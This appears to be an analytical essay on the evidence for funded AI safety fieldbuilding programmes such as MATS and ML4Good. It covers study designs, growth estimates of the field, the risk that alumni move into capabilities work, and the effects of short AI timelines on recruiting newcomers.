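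None of the 17 programmes in Thomas-Walters's audit had published a comparison group, not even a follow-up of rejected applicants. They include most of the best-known programmes: MATS, BlueDot, Constellation's Astra fellowship, Kairos and the technical bootcamp ARENA. ARENA and MATS do publish reports that discuss their limitations. ML4Good, which was not in the audit, responded to it by publishing an impact assessment with a response rate and a full cost per outcome. It plans to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

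There is one controlled study of something close to a funded programme. Fodor and Tidmarsh (2024), who helped organize the EAGxAustralia conference in 2023, surveyed attendees and people on a mailing list who did not attend, both before the event and six months later, and compared how much each group had changed. With 78 people in total, they found no credible difference on any of 20 measures, including volunteering and applying for jobs at effective altruism organizations. For most measures, they could rule out effects larger than about 20%.

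This study is a useful corrective to the positive feedback that conferences usually collect, but it provides little evidence about careers. The two groups differed from the start, and the final sample contained only about 15% of attendees. If a conference transformed the careers of 2% of attendees and no one else's, a study of this size would almost certainly miss the effect. The 12% of people in the 2023 survey who named such conferences could be those rare cases.

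### A study that the programmes could run

Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who narrowly got into a programme with those who narrowly missed out. Selection is noisy, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. The full version of this comparison is called a regression discontinuity design. Eighteen months later, a researcher could check how many in each group work full-time on AI safety, mostly from public profiles. The programmes already have the application scores, but they would need a legal basis, such as consent, to use them this way.

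Most cohorts are too small to study alone, so several programmes would have to pool their data. MATS is probably the best placed to start. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 round, roughly 600 reached the last stage and about 120 received offers. In the last stage each mentor ranks their own applicants, so there is no single cut-off score, but a researcher could still compare the people just above and just below each mentor's cut-off.

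Kidd mostly objects to a stricter test, in which MATS would admit some applicants by lottery. The mentors are volunteers who want to choose whom they work with, and Kidd thinks there is too little time before very advanced AI to risk a weaker cohort. A retrospective comparison avoids both problems. Someone who selects participants for ML4Good raised a better objection, that a programme runs mainly for its best few people, while a comparison at the cut-off measures the effect on the weakest ones it admits. Thomas-Walters replied that the best participants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both are probably right, so such a study would be more useful for deciding whether to expand a programme than whether to run it at all.

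Coefficient Giving may know more than it has published. According to Kidd, it has carried out several detailed internal investigations of MATS, but outsiders can't tell whether these compared participants with rejected applicants.

### The growth of the field

The field has grown. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that it has about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with 600 in technical work and 500 in governance, advocacy and similar work, compared with its author's estimate of 400 for 2022. Other figures are vaguer. BlueDot refers to "only a few thousand people", and Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, suggests that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight.

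Going from 400 to 1,100 in three years would mean growth of about 40% a year, but part of the increase comes from including organizations that the old estimate missed. The author's fitted trends give only 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for other staff. The author guessed each organization's headcount from staff pages, LinkedIn and published work. One commenter noticed that revisions keep raising the figures for past years and suggested that the true current number might be 50% to 100% higher.

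Capacity-building grants rose over the same years, but this does not show that they caused the growth. ChatGPT made AI risk a mainstream subject, and governments and companies began hiring. About 135 of the 1,100 people work at British, European and American government bodies that have existed only since 2023 or 2024. Funded fellowships may well have trained some of them, but governments created the jobs. Some of the growth also comes directly from the grants, since the count includes 48 people at MATS, Constellation and LISA, three of the team's largest grantees. A grant that pays for another organizer raises the count even if that organizer never recruits anybody.

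The number of jobs may now matter more than the number of people who want them. Weronika Żurek, whose review of the talent shortage Thomas-Walters cites, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish AI safety research programmes in 2026. That is about twice the estimated size of the whole field a year earlier. Żurek thinks the field is short of senior mentors, experienced operators, fieldbuilders and grantmakers. A programme that produces one such person could be worth far more than one that places ten junior researchers in jobs that already attract many applicants.

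## Whether growing the field could do harm or come too late

A programme that reliably changes careers can still do harm. Someone who learns machine-learning research at a safety bootcamp can use those skills for capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful. Readers raised this and other objections in the comments on *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, and Bergal (as abergal) answered some of them.

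### People who end up in capabilities work

One commenter worried that capacity-building supplies AI companies with staff and so brings transformative AI closer. Another replied with a hypothetical example in which the world has 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS adds 500 people to each group. The ratio of capabilities to safety researchers would then fall from 10:1 to 7:1, which the second commenter called "much better", even though they considered it very pessimistic to assume an even split of the new researchers.

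The ratio is the right measure if transformative AI arrives once capabilities researchers have done a fixed amount of work. Suppose 10,000 capabilities researchers would need ten years, during which 1,000 safety researchers would do 10,000 person-years of work. With 500 more people in each group, transformative AI would arrive about six months sooner, but safety researchers would have done roughly 14,300 person-years of work by then, 43% more.

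However, extra safety researchers can't speed up everything. A legislature may need just as many years to pass a law and see how it works, however many people study alignment, so the six months are lost for that purpose. The ratio can also improve while the situation gets much worse. If the programme had sent 4,500 people into capabilities work and 500 into safety, the ratio would still have fallen slightly, to 9.7:1, but transformative AI would arrive three years sooner, with only about 3% more safety research. Judging whether a programme does net good requires knowing how many people it sends each way and having some idea of how much each of them matters.

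MATS has published the most data on where its alumni work. In *MATS alumni impact analysis*, 49% of the 72 respondents were working or interning on alignment or control (limiting the damage a misaligned system could do). Another 29% did alignment research independently, and one person (1.4%) worked on capabilities. Leaving out the independent researchers, the commenter calculated that three people worked in capabilities for every 100 in safety. The true ratio may be higher, because the response rate was low and alumni who had moved to capabilities jobs may have been less willing to tell an alignment programme.

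In another comment under Bergal's essay, someone who refers to MATS graduates as "our alumni" reports longer-run career data in which eight alumni work in safety roles for each one in capabilities. That is about four times the survey's rate of capabilities work.

The same commenter estimates that adding one typical safety researcher would roughly cancel out the harm of adding 100 typical capabilities researchers, though they think a figure of ten "isn't crazy" either. In May 2023, MATS had put the number at 5 to 10. The alumni data has only one capabilities researcher for every eight safety researchers, and eight safety researchers would offset about 800 capabilities researchers on the newer estimate and at least 40 on the older one.

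These estimates are guesses. MATS justified its 2023 figure by saying that safety research had more easy discoveries left and that most capabilities researchers "do pointless stuff like image generation". The second reason is a poor fit for some MATS alumni. *MATS alumni impact analysis* describes the jobs of three alumni who chose the capabilities category, two of whom answered too late to be in the statistics. Two of the three jobs were at Anthropic, including one on the pretraining team, which works on the stage of training where a model gains most of its general ability. Someone in that job probably does far more to speed up frontier AI than the median capabilities researcher. Still, MATS would be harmful on balance only if one such person did more harm than eight safety researchers do good.

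MATS also argued in 2023 that most of its participants would have worked in AI anyway. The typical participant was a graduate student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and MATS paid significantly less than an industry internship. If that is right, the programme mostly diverts people who might otherwise have gone into capabilities work. This defence is weaker for a beginners' course that introduces economists or lawyers to machine learning, although few of them are likely to join a pretraining team.

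### Safety jobs inside AI companies

The eight-to-one ratio also depends on what counts as a safety role. In the 2024 survey, alumni on the safety teams of leading AI companies generally described their work as alignment or control. Suppose, for illustration, that four of every eight alumni in safety roles work at these companies. Someone who thinks those jobs do no good would put the ratio of safety to capabilities roles at four to one, and someone who thinks they do as much harm as capabilities work would put it at four to five.

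A serious argument for the harsher view is that safety research can make a model reliable enough to sell, and the company can spend the revenue on a more powerful one. One commenter on Bergal's essay distinguishes methods that control current models from methods that would still work on systems far smarter than people. If companies always deploy models slightly more powerful than the first kind of method can handle, improving those methods might only speed up progress to models on which the methods fail.

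Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has urged safety-minded staff to leave frontier AI companies. In an open letter to the researchers he trained and those who learned from his work, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he admits that for years he believed whatever allowed him to keep doing the work he loved. An alumnus at an AI company who has to choose between "alignment" and "capabilities" on a form faces a similar temptation.

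The usual reply is that someone else would take the job. A commenter in *agrippa's shortform*, an older thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that the replacements would be less safety-conscious, and that safety research may require knowledge of the newest kinds of AI. The first point is reasonable, but if someone else would fill these jobs anyway, training programmes also deserve less credit for filling them.

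People also change jobs. For example, Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI companies' systems. Benton (2026) argues in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. Someone who agrees with Bengio could therefore still value a few years at a company if they lead to a job overseeing it. Such moves make a single survey of alumni jobs a poor guide, since Benton would have counted as a company employee in July and an outside evaluator a few months later.

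### The founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

Counting alumni also misses rare events. One additional frontier AI company could cancel out the good done by many productive fellowships, just as one organization like Apollo Research could justify many unproductive ones. A commenter under Bergal's essay argues that earlier efforts to build a community around existential risk led, loosely speaking, to DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that if those companies count, capacity-building has probably been "strongly net negative to date".

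People inside that community have said similar things. Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community* (2023) quotes a comment credited to Ben Pace and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. According to the comment, alignment ideas, effective altruism and the rationality community played a substantial role in founding all three companies and had a large effect on how soon advanced AI would arrive. The comment expresses a preference for a world without any of the three, though with much uncertainty. The blogger agrees about the influence but is more pleased about it.

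The links are real. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, had read Yudkowsky's arguments about superintelligence and commented on LessWrong, and Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI money in its early years. But in these cases the community contributed ideas, contacts and funding more than the kind of courses and fellowships Coefficient Giving now funds.

Habryka replies to the commenter that a strongly negative net effect is plausible but not obvious. He argues that anyone who counts the costs broadly enough to include three companies has to count the benefits just as broadly. Those include a long public record of altruistic concern about the problem and a community that people can turn to for help understanding what to do about AI. Bergal similarly answers that a world without the movement would have gained little time and would now be facing the risks "more blindly".

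Suppose that without the movement, transformative AI would come three years later but serious preparation would start five years later. The world would then have two years less to prepare without the movement. If the two numbers were swapped, it would have two years more. Nobody knows the real numbers, so we can't tell whether the total is positive, even if we count the benefits properly. Bergal's better argument is that so much money and interest now flow into AI for other reasons that new programmes can't accelerate it nearly as much as the early movement could. Founding OpenAI in 2015 may have been a mistake, but that is weak evidence that funding a bootcamp in 2026 would be one too.

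Habryka's main complaint is that some capacity-building is predictably extremely good and some extremely bad, and that the bad kind undermines what the good kind has achieved. When another commenter asked how to tell them apart, he offered a rough test. The bad kind mostly sends people to places where the incentives favour building more powerful AI or gaining personal power, while the good kind mostly puts them in positions where their main incentive is to help others understand the situation accurately. He added that no short description captures his full view.

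Tarbell's journalism fellowships would probably do well on this test. A programme that mostly supplies staff to AI companies would do badly, even if every graduate joined a safety team. Two of Bergal's nine career stories are about people at such companies: Neel Nanda works at Google DeepMind, and Gabriel Wu works on alignment at OpenAI. Bergal presents both as doing valuable work, but Habryka's test would raise doubts about where they do it. The test would also count against policy careers, because government is full of people seeking power, and it happens to favour discussion platforms like the one Habryka runs. A funder could still learn something from it by asking where a programme's past participants now work and what their employers reward.

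### Newcomers and automated research

Newcomers who choose the right jobs may still arrive too late. One commenter guessed that about half the people who started working on AI safety in the following year would never become as good at research as the best AI systems. The commenter expected AI to surpass top experts in all areas around 2028, and already favored giving less priority to the earliest stages of recruitment.

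Bergal accepts some of this for high-school students. Otherwise, she says, most capacity-building still looks very good even if little time remains, because people, including some university students, often do useful work within a year of getting involved. But she is describing people who succeeded, and the bar for useful work rises as AI improves. Someone who starts in December 2026 and needs a year to become useful would have only one productive year before the end of 2028. A weekend workshop that recruits such a person could still be well worth running, but a year would be a lot of a good organizer's time to use on recruiting them.

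Another commenter doubted the forecast even for research. The commenter argued that capacity-building attracts very able people who already use AI models to improve their skills, and that nobody needs five years of research experience to be useful. The first commenter agreed that five years wasn't necessary but expected newcomers to spend their time managing AI agents. Those without some minimum knowledge of AI safety, the first commenter thought, would soon lose even that job to another agent. They would also struggle to find mentors and collaborators, who would gain little from working with them.

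The danger probably varies with the kind of work. When an experiment has a measurable result, an AI agent can try a method, check the score and try another. There is no such score for deciding which experiments are worth running, so human experience in making those decisions may stay useful for longer.

Newcomers have little of that experience. *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a similar difficulty in software. Senior engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, while junior engineers often accept it uncritically. Software employers expect to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years. A programme that gives newcomers close contact with experienced researchers may therefore stay useful longer than one that mainly teaches technical methods, if newcomers can learn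 judgment that way in the time available.

Several commenters thought the objection too focused on research. One argued that people in AI safety do most of their good by helping others understand the risks and what might reduce them. The original commenter agreed that the objection applies much less to policy and communication. Another reader pointed out that the field also needs managers, recruiters and operations staff, and that much capacity-building effort now goes into finding them.

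The lack of time can also be a reason to hurry. One commenter expected much more money for AI safety soon, partly from Anthropic donors, and argued that there would then be too few good people and projects to spend it on. Programmes take time to set up, so it would be a mistake to wait for the money before training people. But this mainly supports training people who can lead projects or assess grants, since a surplus of junior applicants wouldn't relieve that shortage.

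### Harms that Bergal concedes

In an appendix, Bergal lists ways capacity-building can backfire. A project might misrepresent important ideas to a large audience, put off people who would otherwise have been sympathetic, or give influence to people who make the field worse. She calls these effects "real and material" and mentions Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, as an example of a substantial negative. Her best guess is that the work has still been very positive overall, but she gives no calculation.

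Surveys of people in the field mostly miss those whom the field put off. Someone who gains influence through a fellowship and later misuses that influence may look for years like one of the fellowship's greatest successes.

Fast growth can also lower the quality of thinking in a field. In 2023 MATS acknowledged that its participants might adopt their mentors' assumptions. A month into the in-person phase, it required each participant to write a plan explaining which danger their project addressed and how it would help. It also told participants to "download but don't defer" when learning how their mentors saw the problem. These are sensible precautions, although MATS offered no evidence that they worked.

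Bergal advises sceptics to consider specific projects for specific groups, because someone can doubt the value of some kinds of capacity-building and still want more of others. Her view is therefore closer to Habryka's than their different overall assessments suggest.

Some of the harm falls on other causes. The commenter who objected to the pressure on people in fields like public health had met dozens of people who felt it, regardless of their skills or interests. One person replied that AI is an emergency, and that two doctors with a public health background now do exceptional work on its risks. Another commenter agreed that some people shouldn't switch, but thought that many able people stay away because they underestimate themselves. Kairos has tried to word its decision emails for both groups, encouraging some applicants to consider other paths and others not to read too much into one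 rejection.

The two doctors' cases show that such a move can work, but not what public health lost when they left. The old field loses an experienced person's work immediately, while the new field gains it only after the person has retrained, so short timelines make the exchange worse. For example, someone who leaves public health in December 2026 and retrains for a year will, by the end of 2028, have given up two years of expert work for one year of work as a beginner.
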